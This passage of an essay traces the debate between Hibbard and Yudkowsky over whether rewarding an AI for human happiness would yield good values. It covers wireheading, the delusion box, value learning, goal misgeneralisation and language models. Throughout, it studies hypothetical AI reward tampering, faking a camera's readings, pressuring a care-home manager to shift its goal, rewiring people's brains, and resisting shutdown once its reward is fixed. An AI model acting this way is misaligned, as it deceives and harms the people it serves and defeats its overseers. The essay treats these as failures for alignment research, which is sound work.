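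Yudkowsky's argument that builders gain little by commanding a machine that will ignore them is strong when they cannot control what their AI values, but much weaker when they can. He expected builders with that control to be fair because he thought anyone who understood enough to have it would not use it for something "so small and mean", but this is only a hope about people's characters. Once somebody solved Yudkowsky's problem of how to control an AI's values, Hibbard's problem of whether builders would use that control fairly would become the urgent one.

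Hibbard still held this view in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012). He wrote that he was more afraid of an AI that accurately knew the values of its rich and powerful masters, and dominated everyone else for their benefit, than of one that failed to learn human values. He suspected that experts who dismissed the risks of AI had considered only a machine escaping human control, not one that did exactly what a small group wanted.

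### Drugs, mannequins and a wife's voice

Hibbard thought a simple reward would be enough to start with, because an intelligent mind would build on it. In a message written on Mother's Day, 11 May 2003, he gave the example of a baby, who loves its mother because of touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As the baby learns, it forms a model of its mother and her surroundings, which connects these simple values to a rich set of values about her. An AI rewarded for smiles and happy voices would likewise develop a model of what makes people happy over a lifetime, and its values could change as people's values did.

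On 29 May Yudkowsky objected that "euphoride", an imaginary happiness drug, would satisfy a reward for happy faces, voices and body language, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the AI would appear to work for as long as it lacked the physical ability to replace people, or expected to lose if it tried, so its makers could learn nothing from its good behaviour during that time.

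Hibbard replied the next morning that Yudkowsky's argument described a tight loop between stimulus and response, which had nothing to do with intelligence. He wrote that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of what it does. Its model of the world would connect happiness with family life, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, poor health and drug addiction. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, and that his own model of the world gave him no reason to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording. He complained that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any values defined in terms of something observable.

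To see how far this answer works, suppose a recogniser scores people's apparent happiness from 0 to 10 each day, and the AI is considering three plans.

| Plan | Day 1 | Each of the next nine days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people live ordinary lives | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Give them a drug that wears off badly | 10 | 2 | 28 |
| Alter their brains permanently | 0 | 10 | 90 |

An AI that looks one day ahead hands out the drug. Hibbard was right that this machine is stupid and that foresight would stop it from doing this. But an AI that looks ten days ahead alters everybody's brains instead, and the further ahead it looks, the better that plan becomes. Its model may well include the fact that people are usually happy because of their families and friends, but it will also show that operating on their brains produces a higher score.

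Hibbard's example of his wife counts against his design. He was repelled by the doll and the tape recording because he cared about her. Her voice mattered to him as a sign of how she was, but his design rewarded the AI for the sign itself.

### What Hibbard took back

By 2008 Hibbard had changed the goal from happiness to "long-term life satisfaction" and made it part of a proposed social contract. The contract would require any mind much more intelligent than a normal human to value the satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. Hibbard (2012) acknowledged in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that the AI would maximise its reinforcement by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He described this as one case of a general problem with reinforcement learning, and credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with having explained it, Hutter in a 2005 book on the mathematics of ideal agents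 and Dewey in "Learning What to Value", a paper for the AGI-11 conference in 2011.

Yudkowsky had objected in 2006 that Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard did not accept this. He maintained that he had already explained the mistake in that claim, and he called it moot now that he had admitted the "true error".

The two objections differ. An AI that drugs people or alters their brains gets a high score even from a perfect recogniser, because the people really are smiling and reporting that they are satisfied. An AI that builds mannequins gets one only if the recogniser mistakes them for people. Better recognition would therefore prevent the mannequins, but not the drugging or brain alteration. In 2012 Hibbard accepted the objection about altering people but still rejected the one about imitating them. Yudkowsky had raised both in the same sentence nine years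 earlier, but Hibbard credited him with neither in the note.

Hibbard did not explain why Hutter and Dewey persuaded him when Yudkowsky had not, but their approach may have been part of the reason. Hutter had defined an ideal agent called AIXI, which considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but in theory no agent does better. Hibbard could hardly dismiss AIXI as too crude to count as intelligent, as he could with a machine that made mannequins.

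### The delusion box

According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had also argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. In 2011, Ring and Orseau formalized a similar argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a device between the agent and the world, which they called a delusion box. Each of the agent's actions consists of an ordinary action in the world and a small program that the box runs on whatever the world sends back. At first this program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that always reports the maximum reward of 1.

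Let *p* be the agent's estimate of the probability that it has such a box, and *r* the average reward it expects without using it. Programming the box is worth at least *p*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × 1, on the generous assumption that an agent without a box would earn the full reward honestly. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

*p* > 1 / (2 − *r*).

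The threshold is about 71% if honest work brings an average reward of 0.6, and about 91% if it brings 0.9. A higher reward for honest work delays the tampering but doesn't prevent it, because an agent that explores its world can become as sure as it needs to be that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau found that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. One pursues a goal defined by what it observes, so it shows itself the right observations. The other tries to predict its observations, so it feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box constantly, since it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argued for these results but did not claim to have proved all of them rigorously.

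The reward-seeking agent resembles a drug addict, but Ring and Orseau pointed out that it keeps its ability to reason and to receive information from the world. They also considered a case in which the world can alter the agent's code. Once the agent has fixed its reward at the maximum, only damage to its code can take the reward away, so under reasonable conditions it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. People who wanted to switch it off would be a threat to it.

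Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, called the delusion box a precise analogy to an experiment that Olds and Milner reported in 1954. They had connected a wire to the reward centre of a rat's brain, and the rat could push a bar to send a current through the wire. Researchers still call this kind of behaviour "wireheading".

### Reward as evidence

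Dewey argued that a reinforcement learner in the real world has the goal of maximising its expected rewards, and that this is not what its makers want. Muehlhauser quoted this argument to Hibbard in 2012. Dewey proposed instead a value learner, an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and treats experience as evidence about it.

The two kinds of agent choose their actions by similar formulas. Let *a* be an action the agent is considering and *h* a complete history of everything it might do and observe, up to a final step *m*. In slightly simplified notation, the agent picks the action with the highest V(*a*):

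- **Reward maximiser:** V(*a*) = Σₕ P(*h* | *a*) × (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ)
- **Value learner:** V(*a*) = Σₕ P(*h* | *a*) × Σᵤ P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*)

Both agents weight each possible history by its probability. The reward maximiser scores a history by adding up its rewards. The value learner scores it by averaging its utility under every candidate utility function *U*, weighted by the probability that *U* is correct given everything in the history. It may still receive rewards, but only as evidence about which *U* is correct.

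Take an AI that runs a care home, where a camera scores the residents' apparent happiness from 0 to 1. The AI can look after the residents, or it can neglect them and tape a photograph of smiling faces over the lens. Suppose the value learner thinks it 95% likely that its designers want the residents to live well, and 5% likely that they want a high camera score. Neither plan gives it new evidence about what the designers want.

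| | Look after the residents | Tape a photograph over the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Camera score | 0.6 | 1 |
| How well the residents live | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Value to the reward maximiser | 0.6 | 1 |
| Value to the value learner | 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145 |

The reward maximiser and the value learner agree completely about what each plan would lead to, but the reward maximiser covers the lens while the value learner looks after the residents. The value learner does this because it gives the residents' welfare a probability of 95%. If that probability had been below about 44%, it would have covered the lens with the photograph too.

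The agent gets its probabilities from P(*U* | *h*), the rule for how experience counts as evidence about the goal. According to *value learners and wireheading*, a post on LessWrong, this rule prevents wireheading in the traditional sense, because the agent updates its utility function by an abstract calculation and not by a physical process that it could interfere with. In the post's example, a drone that delivers sandwiches has to judge each action by the utility function it will have afterwards. Otherwise it would have little reason to find out what the customer ordered.

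But an agent that judges actions in this way may also try to influence the evidence. Suppose the care-home AI can pester an exhausted manager into signing a statement that only the camera score matters, and its designers told it to take signed statements at face value. Once the manager signs, the AI gives a 90% probability to the hypothesis that only the camera score matters. Getting the signature and then covering the lens is worth 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.91, which is more than looking after the residents is worth. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats this as a separate danger from direct wireheading, because the agent shifts the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy. The designers could tell the AI to ignore signatures it got by pestering, but they would have to think of that beforehand.

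### Caring about what is out of sight

Hibbard offered his own way round the delusion box. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should first infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the state of things in the model. Among the programs that might describe its environment, it picks the one that best explains its history, with a preference for short programs. If *q* is that program and *z* is a possible sequence of its internal states, the utility of a history *h* is

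*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*),

where the sum runs over the possible sequences *z*.

Hibbard again took the idea from his own motives. As he wrote, he could not see his dogs, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and because he could not hear them, he believed they were resting. He cared about their well-being and judged it from his model of the world rather than from what he could see or hear at that moment. The design would now reflect what he had felt about his wife in 2003.

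His main example is a world of three switches. At each step, the second switch copies the first switch's previous position, and the third copies the second's. The first turns on if the other two previously differed and off if they matched, except that 1% of the time it does the opposite. The agent can see the first and third switches and scores a point whenever it correctly names the position of the second. It also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite what it sees.

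An agent that keeps watching always knows the second switch's position, because it saw the first switch in the same position one step earlier. If it blinds itself, the random reversals gradually make its predictions less accurate, and after 100 steps it would be right only about 66% of the time. It can predict this loss from its model, so it leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent would use the box, because its score depends only on what comes out of it.

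Hibbard acknowledged that he had argued from examples and had not proved that any broad class of agents would avoid deluding themselves. In a world without randomness, an agent with a perfect model would also have no reason to keep observing its environment. The argument also requires the agent's model to be accurate, though he thought that agents with bad models would fail in simpler ways than wireheading. His example in the 2013 note was mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. He used the same approach in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

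*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives a counterexample to the general hope that defining an agent's utility function on the state of the world is enough to stop it from tampering with its reward. Such a function can assign maximum utility to a state in which the agent has set its own reward to 1, and an agent with that function would tamper even if it were not deceived about anything. The paper also reports Hibbard's private reply that his model-based functions were different in spirit from the ones it analysed.

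The approach also does not by itself correct the error Hibbard admitted in September 2012. If the utility function is "people are satisfied", an AI with an excellent model of the world will correctly judge that the people whose brains it has altered are satisfied, and count this as success. In his note, Hibbard named another paper, "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", as the replacement for his earlier designs.

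### What still has to be specified

Hibbard's agent starts out before it has learned the model on which its utility function depends, so its designers have to describe what they care about in a form the agent can later match to something in that model. Hibbard's example was "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", with John Smith identified by his name and address, a physical description and photographs. If nothing in the model fits the description, the agent fails or goes on searching. The agent would probably find it harder to recognise John Smith's health than John Smith himself, and harder still to recognise whether his life is going as he would wish.

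A value learner needs a set of candidate utility functions, a starting probability for each, and a rule for how evidence changes those probabilities. In the 2012 dialogue, Muehlhauser doubted that anyone understood "learn human values and maximize their satisfaction" well enough to write these down. He did not know whether "human" should include simulated people, or whether "values" meant the reward signals in a person's brain or what the person would endorse after reflection. Soares's later MIRI paper, *The Value Learning Problem*, described several unsolved problems with learning values from labelled examples.

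Hibbard was more optimistic. He pointed out that programs that learned from large amounts of real speech and writing had done better than the rules linguists had spent generations writing. He expected the same for values, and argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn what people value. Muehlhauser answered that "capability does not imply motivation". The comparison with language remains a good one, but it concerns only how a machine could learn what people value. The care-home AI may know what the residents would prefer and still cover the lens.

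Hibbard accepted that people's preferences are often inconsistent, that propaganda changes them, and that some groups want to subjugate or destroy others. He thought designers might have to use "semantic surgery" to remove such hostile wishes from the values they gave the AI. But he did not think the solution had to be perfect. Nearly everybody regards human extinction as close to the worst possible outcome, so any reasonable way of combining people's values should lead the AI to avoid it.

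In June 2012, Muehlhauser replied that people would hate many futures in which humanity survives. In one of his examples, AIs adjust the reward systems in people's brains and leave the people lying on the ground, attached to drips. Less than three months later, Hibbard admitted that his own design would have given an AI a reason to do something very similar.

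## Whether greater intelligence would correct mistaken values

Hibbard thought from the start that the objection about smiling faces contradicted itself. In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his chapter on the risks of AI, which quoted Hibbard's 2001 column and asked whether the kind of AI it described would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard answered that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's AI had to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to distinguish a smiley face from a human face.

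Yudkowsky gave two reasons why greater intelligence might not correct mistaken values. He argued that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people would. He also argued that an AI could know what people want and have no reason to act on it. Evidence against one argument may not count against the other, and people who conflated them caused much of the later confusion.

### Fifteen labelled examples

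Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smiling person. Even a trivial program can do that by checking whether the two pictures are the same string of ones and zeros. But to classify the pictures, someone has to decide whether smileys count as smiles, and the picture of a smiley doesn't contain that decision.

His example had 15 labelled items, three of them smiles, and 18 new items that the AI meets after it becomes a superintelligence. The new items include smileys, galaxies and "nanofactories", machines that build things molecule by molecule. He listed two ways of sorting the new items, which amount to the two rules in this table.

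| Item | Number in the labelled set | Teacher's label | Number in the new set | Rule 1: smiling people | Rule 2: anything smile-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles | 3 | Yes | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Smileys | 0 | None | 3 | No | Yes |
| Dogs | 6 | No | 3 | No | No |
| Cats | 3 | No | 3 | No | No |
| Boats | 2 | No | 2 | No | No |
| Cars | 1 | No | 0 | No | No |
| Galaxies | 0 | None | 3 | No | No |
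| Nanofactories | 0 | None | 2 | No | No |

Both rules classify all 15 labelled items correctly and disagree only about the three smileys, so the AI can't find out which rule its teachers meant by studying the labels harder. Other rules also fit. One is "any human being", because the labelled set contains no frowning people. Yudkowsky reused the example two years later with frowns among the negative items, which excludes that rule but still doesn't settle how to classify the smileys.

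Fifteen examples can fit a very large number of rules. Suppose the AI describes each item by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it has eyes and whether it is bigger than a hand. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible descriptions, and a rule assigns yes or no to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Fifteen labelled items with different descriptions fix 15 of those assignments, which leaves 2¹⁰⁰⁹ rules, a number with 304 digits. For any description the AI has not seen, exactly half of the remaining rules assign yes and half assign no. Each label for a new description halves the number of remaining rules, so the teachers would have to label all 1,024 descriptions to get down to one rule, and the AI would then have nothing left to infer.

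This is the problem of underdetermination. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) did a similar count for black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such images, and the number of ways to sort them into two groups is 2 raised to the power of that number. He concluded that learning from labels depends almost entirely on "inductive bias", the learner's built-in tendency to favor some rules over others. Most learners favor rules that are simple by some measure, but that measure may not match their teachers' idea of simplicity.

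More computing power would not close that gap. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story, perhaps untrue, about an army neural network that was meant to detect camouflaged tanks but learned to detect cloudy days instead. He remarked that someone who had wanted a weather detector would have thought the network just as stupid for learning to detect tanks.

The count shows that something besides the examples must decide the new cases, but the learner may still decide them well. Children face the same problem when they learn the word "dog", and they usually get it right after a few examples. Hibbard would therefore have had a good defence if any machine that could learn a great deal also tended to share human preferences among rules.

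### Categories that depend on what people want

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* gave reasons to doubt that greater intelligence would correct mistaken values. What counts as a smile depends on why somebody is asking. A person sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Someone choosing a goal for an AI would refuse to count a realistic tiny sculpture of a smiling face, because they don't want a galaxy full of them. Yudkowsky called the category needed for the AI's goal "unnatural", since its boundary depends on a person's complicated values. He thought Hibbard had mistaken that boundary for a plain fact about smiles, without noticing that his own values determined it.

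New technology also produces cases that the old examples do not cover. Terri Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose relatives fought in court over whether to remove the tube that kept her alive. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that had learned from labelled pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece. The pictures would not help it with her case, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support and the considerations that matter in her case had no effect on how people labelled the pictures.

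In an email of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky also offered an explanation for why the smiley plan looks so stupid. He wrote that AI researchers tend to measure stupidity by distance from their own goals, a mistake he said he had made himself for some years. People use their intelligence to look for plans that rank high by their own standards, so a plan that ranks extremely low looks to them like bad reasoning, even if it is a very good plan for achieving something else.

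In the comments on *Magical Categories*, Shane Legg objected that the ability to form reliable deep abstractions was a key to intelligence, perhaps the key, so a highly intelligent machine would be unlikely to confuse smileys with happy people. Yudkowsky replied that an AI studying people would form a category of things they approve of, because it needs to predict their behavior. But people also approve of bribes and of lies they haven't seen through, he argued, and they would call something right only if they would still approve of it after learning the facts and thinking for a long time. An AI that only needs to predict or manipulate people has no use for this narrower category, because most people will never get the chance to learn and think that much.

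In the post, Yudkowsky likened Hibbard's plan to programming a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing games, which he presented as a naive hope of the 1950s. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by training a neural network on games against itself, although it also searched ahead through possible moves. Neural networks turned out to be much better at learning complicated boundaries than Yudkowsky had suggested.

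### Rewarding an AI for agreeing with people

Hibbard first argued in 2006 that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one primitive algorithm. He saw reinforcement learning as a way of stating a problem that many algorithms might solve, including some that nobody had invented. He counted evolution as an example and thought human brains showed that the approach could produce intelligence. Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard had not presented any algorithm without the alleged flaw, and that anyone can rescue a plan by saying that some unspecified implementation would work.

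In his second defence, on 15 June, Hibbard wrote that people constantly rely on agreeing with one another about what things are, and that they agree almost unanimously that a tiny smiley is not a human. He accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that the AI should "classify in the same way humans do". He argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would learn to do so if agreement with humans reinforced its classifications, as it already did in his 2004 design.

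Yudkowsky had criticised that design three days earlier. He argued that if people's agreement is the AI's reward, the AI must also learn from examples what counts as agreement, and it might include tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" In 2008 he imagined the same AI mass-producing things it classified as similar to programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

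Adding human judges therefore replaces the original problem with that of defining what counts as a judge and what counts as a yes. This might still work, because the teachers can show a weak AI smileys, dolls and loudspeakers and say no to each. But they are unlikely to think of everything, and a weak AI cannot build the objects that would reveal its mistake. Yudkowsky wrote that once it can, it will be too late, because a vast number of smileys will outweigh the teachers' "frantic frowns". How far a few well-chosen corrections would carry over to new cases depends on how learners generalise, and nobody in 2006 had much evidence about that.

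### The coin at the end of the level

Some evidence came later from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. When they tested it with the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran competently to the end of the level, but it ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it.

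Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward on every training level, and the agent had learned to reach the end. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. They found the same thing in a maze, where an agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

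The agent's score alone could hide the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the randomly placed coin 59.13% of the time, but the baseline agent collected it 55.50% of the time. The standard agent probably did slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The paper also describes a method called ACE. An agent using it kept learning on the new levels without any reward information there, and did learn to go for the coin.

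More varied training also helped, and not much variety was needed. Di Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became less common as they randomized the coin's position in more of the training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with training coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level. It had never seen a coin in the other 80% during training, so its rewards had not determined what it would do there. In this case, the network's inductive bias led to the behavior its designers wanted.

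The first result supports Yudkowsky, because a correct reward and a perfect record in training did not produce the intended goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still uses it to show that this can happen even when designers specify their goal perfectly. The 20% result gives Hibbard some support, since it suggests that fairly modest variety can be enough. But an agent this simple has no model of what its designers want, so neither result shows whether a more intelligent agent would have corrected itself.

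Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when a wrong goal can survive training. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still fall short of the best possible score on the right one by more than some amount *C*. With scores between 0 and 1, let

- α be the share of distinguishing levels in training,
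- β be their share once people are using the agent,
- ε be how far below the best average score training may stop.

A theorem shows that if α is no larger than ε, an agent that pursues only the wrong goal can pass as well trained and then fall short in use by more than β × *C*. Suppose the coin is out of place on 1 training level in 1,000 (α = 0.001) and training stops within 0.01 of the best score (ε = 0.01). Ignoring the coin lowers the average score by at most 0.001, so training may never remove the habit. If the coin is out of place on 95% of the levels in use (β = 0.95) and *C* is 0.8, the agent then loses more than 0.76 of a possible 1. The theorem establishes that such an agent can exist, but not how often training will produce one.

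The proposed remedy is to keep training the agent on the levels where its score falls furthest short of the best possible agent's, a shortfall called regret. An agent that runs past the coin will keep getting levels with the coin in the middle until it learns to stop for it. An agent trained almost perfectly in this way scores close to the best possible on any mixture of levels from the same set. In experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced the wrong goal.

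This guarantee assumes that the designers can train the agent on the distinguishing levels and reward it correctly there. Both are easy with a coin, but Yudkowsky's argument was about situations that only a superintelligence could bring about, which its designers might not imagine or know how to judge.

He also wrote that the danger arises when people do not understand how the AI is classifying its first examples. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a small case in which people did understand the AI. Its method, SYMPOL, trains agents that follow a decision tree people can read. One such agent consistently reached its goal on a grid with lava, but its tree showed that it had not learned to seek the goal in general. It got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava, and a corrected version then solved the changed grids. Nobody can yet read a large neural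 network nearly as completely.

### What an AI knows and what moves it

Yudkowsky's second answer grants that the AI may understand people perfectly. In the email of 6 June 2006 he complained that people imagine an AI reviewing its own code and handing the code back if it does the wrong thing. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote. If that code makes it pursue smiles, learning that its makers meant something else would not change its goal.

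The economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic, accepted part of this when Yudkowsky asked him which steps of the argument he denied. One step was that AIs are not automatically nice and that "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must have some motive to do it. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest too full of jargon to be sure whether he agreed.

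Hibbard also thought that knowledge would not make a machine kind. In his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, he argued that human values are part of the world, so an AI with an accurate model of the world, such as Hutter's AIXI, would have an accurate model of those values. He wanted to build the AI's utility function from that model. Muehlhauser replied that capability does not imply motivation, so his objection was to the step from the model to the utility function. He thought billions of possible goals would lead a superintelligence to cause human extinction. He compared getting the first superintelligence to learn and maximise human values to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

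He illustrated the problem with a "Golem Genie", an unstoppable genie that says it will return in fifty years to collect a utility function and then enforce it forever. If people ask for as much pleasure as possible, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure. Hibbard answered that reasonable people would not value such a universe, and that an AI "implementing an accurate model of human values" would not either. That is true, but somebody first has to give the genie that model as its utility function.

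Hibbard then relied on his argument that any reasonable way of combining people's values would lead an AI to avoid human extinction, since every reasonable person gives extinction a "maximally negative" value. Muehlhauser had three objections.

| Muehlhauser's objection | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| Most people think some fates are worse than death. | People prefer death only under duress, and a powerful AI could relieve their suffering in other ways. He changed "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal". |
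| Some people think painless extinction would be better than the present state of the world, as the philosopher David Benatar argues. | This does not represent human values, because natural selection made people want to survive and reproduce. |
| Nobody has defined "human" precisely, and a powerful, literal-minded machine could follow a rule against letting people die in ways they would hate. In the story *With Folded Hands*, robots smother people with protection. | The story isn't about extinction. Its author wrote the robots' rule to make the plot work, and the rule leaves out people's wish for liberty. |

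Muehlhauser asked in return whether "human values" included the conclusions people reach by reflection or only their evolved drives. Hibbard ended the dialogue without answering.

The first two objections are minor, since a small minority would hardly change the combined result. The third is much more serious because it raises the same problem as the smileys. An AI that gives the lowest value to a universe without humans needs a rule for what a human is. If tiny dolls satisfy the rule, the AI can kill everyone without causing extinction by its own definition. Hibbard could reply that an AI with a good model of people would not make this mistake, but that would require the designers to have connected the word "human" to the right part of the model. He admitted that he had no proof of a solution to the technical problem, and he attributed the disagreement to different intuitions about how precisely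 a utility function had to be specified to avoid extinction.

### Loosemore's checking code

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State, took Hibbard's side. He attacked a group of similar stories, including one from a 2013 MIRI document in which an AI with the goal of maximising human happiness rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore thought the machine in such stories could not both be too intelligent for anyone to stop and believe that benevolence might mean doing something to people violently against their will. He wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed the jars.

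Loosemore asked why designers could not add "checking code" to compare the AI's motives with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea in 2011, but had repeated his 2001 warning that an AI told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that is supposed to ask its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking first.

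This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's example. The programmers' satisfaction is a quantity that the AI can raise by any means, including by rewiring them, but rewiring them first would violate the condition "Take no drastic action until they have agreed." The designers would still have to specify what counts as agreement and as a drastic action, so the problem illustrated by the tiny speakers would return.

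Loosemore's main argument was about the kind of machine in these stories, which he called Canonical Logical AI. It represents the world in explicit statements, has a goal written in the same form, and calculates expected utility. He thought people who told the stories also assumed a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", by which the machine never reconsiders a conclusion, even when its programmers protest. But a superintelligence, he argued, would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short, so it could not coherently treat its conclusions as beyond question.

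Loosemore predicted that such a machine would notice the contradiction and turn itself into what he called a swarm relaxation intelligence. In this kind of system, huge numbers of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Its values would depend on a great deal of context, so one badly written goal could not ruin everything. He said that the only working general intelligences, about seven billion people, were of this kind, and that none were of the logical kind.

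Loosemore treats a goal as if it were a conclusion. The AI in the jar story can accept that it is fallible, recheck its reasoning and find no mistake, because people in jars really would score higher on its measure. It can also agree that its programmers consider the measure a design error, but this gives it a reason to change only if it already treats their intentions as the standard. Yudkowsky tried to build an AI that did so in 2001. The seven billion examples are also less reassuring than Loosemore suggested, since a good con artist understands his victims' wishes very well. His argument about architecture was stronger. Large language models are much closer to his swarm than to a list of logical statements, and they handle context far better than the genies in these stories.

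Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in a 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care". He granted that a superintelligence would understand what people mean, perhaps better than they do. But he argued that programmers write the goal of a "seed AI", the less intelligent system that later improves itself, before any machine understands human values well enough to help them. They could tell the seed to adopt friendly values once it was clever enough to know what those were, but they would still have to define "friendly" in code, and the seed would improve itself towards whatever that code described.

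In a comment on *Magical Categories*, Bensinger wrote that a superintelligence too dumb to understand human values may make no sense, but that an AI able to program its own superiors could well be that dumb. Another reader replied that he was assuming the AI's goals were separate from the rest of the system, and that if its moral sense could develop along with everything else, self-improvement would improve that too. The reader's design would avoid the problem only if the moral sense was roughly right to begin with. Bensinger's argument depends heavily on timing, because an AI that understood human values while programmers could still change its goals could help them.

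### What language models changed

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could discuss ethical questions sensibly, though it was far from superintelligent. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI should therefore conclude that alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, was easier than it had thought.

Barnett distinguished three achievements: an AI that understands human values but may not reveal what it knows, a function that people can consult and that judges outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person does, and an AI that cares about maximising that function. He argued that GPT-4 came close to providing the function, which MIRI had said for years would be hard to specify. He agreed that MIRI had never expected understanding alone to be the difficulty, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about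 maximising the function. He quoted Soares, who wrote in a paper on value learning that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares described Mickey Mouse ordering a magic broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the room, and Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a picture of AI.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never since 1996 thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He had argued that complicated values are harder to get into an AI's preferences than a simple goal. Another reply from MIRI's side was that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it makes alignment much easier. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger on the phone would be slow, lack context and be less intelligent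 than the AI, whereas designers could build a language model into the AI's own thinking.

One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that the two of them had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. Yudkowsky saw the central role of language models as a small reason for hope and the opacity of deep learning as a much larger reason for pessimism. He also doubted that ordinary human morality was the right thing to extract. He wanted a powerful AI to have unusual values, such as a willingness to accept correction. He thought people's writing would not supply these values because people don't have them, though a commenter pointed out that people do write about them.

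The older texts partly support both Yudkowsky and Barnett. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem of Friendly AI was how to communicate boundaries, such as that of "good", that no training data could fully mark out. GPT-4 learned many such boundaries fairly well from text, so Barnett is right that this view now looks too pessimistic. But Yudkowsky already distinguished knowing what people mean from acting on it in his 2006 emails, so he did not invent the distinction to explain away language models.

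A function that gives good answers may still be a bad target for a powerful optimiser. Suppose a language model misjudges one plan in a million, giving a terrible plan a nearly perfect score. Someone who asks it about ten plans will almost certainly not notice. An AI that searches a billion plans for the highest score will find about 1,000 of the misjudged ones and quite possibly choose one. Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, thought that current models care about people's preferences, and that the difficulty was getting powerful AIs to do so robustly, even under much stronger optimisation. He would be more optimistic if developers could make models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules, without relying on extra filters.

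Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' behaviour, which is close to what Barnett had in mind. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most never define values and rely heavily on "preferences" instead. The reviewers worry that when models replace human judges, people may lose other ways of contesting the values AI systems acquire.

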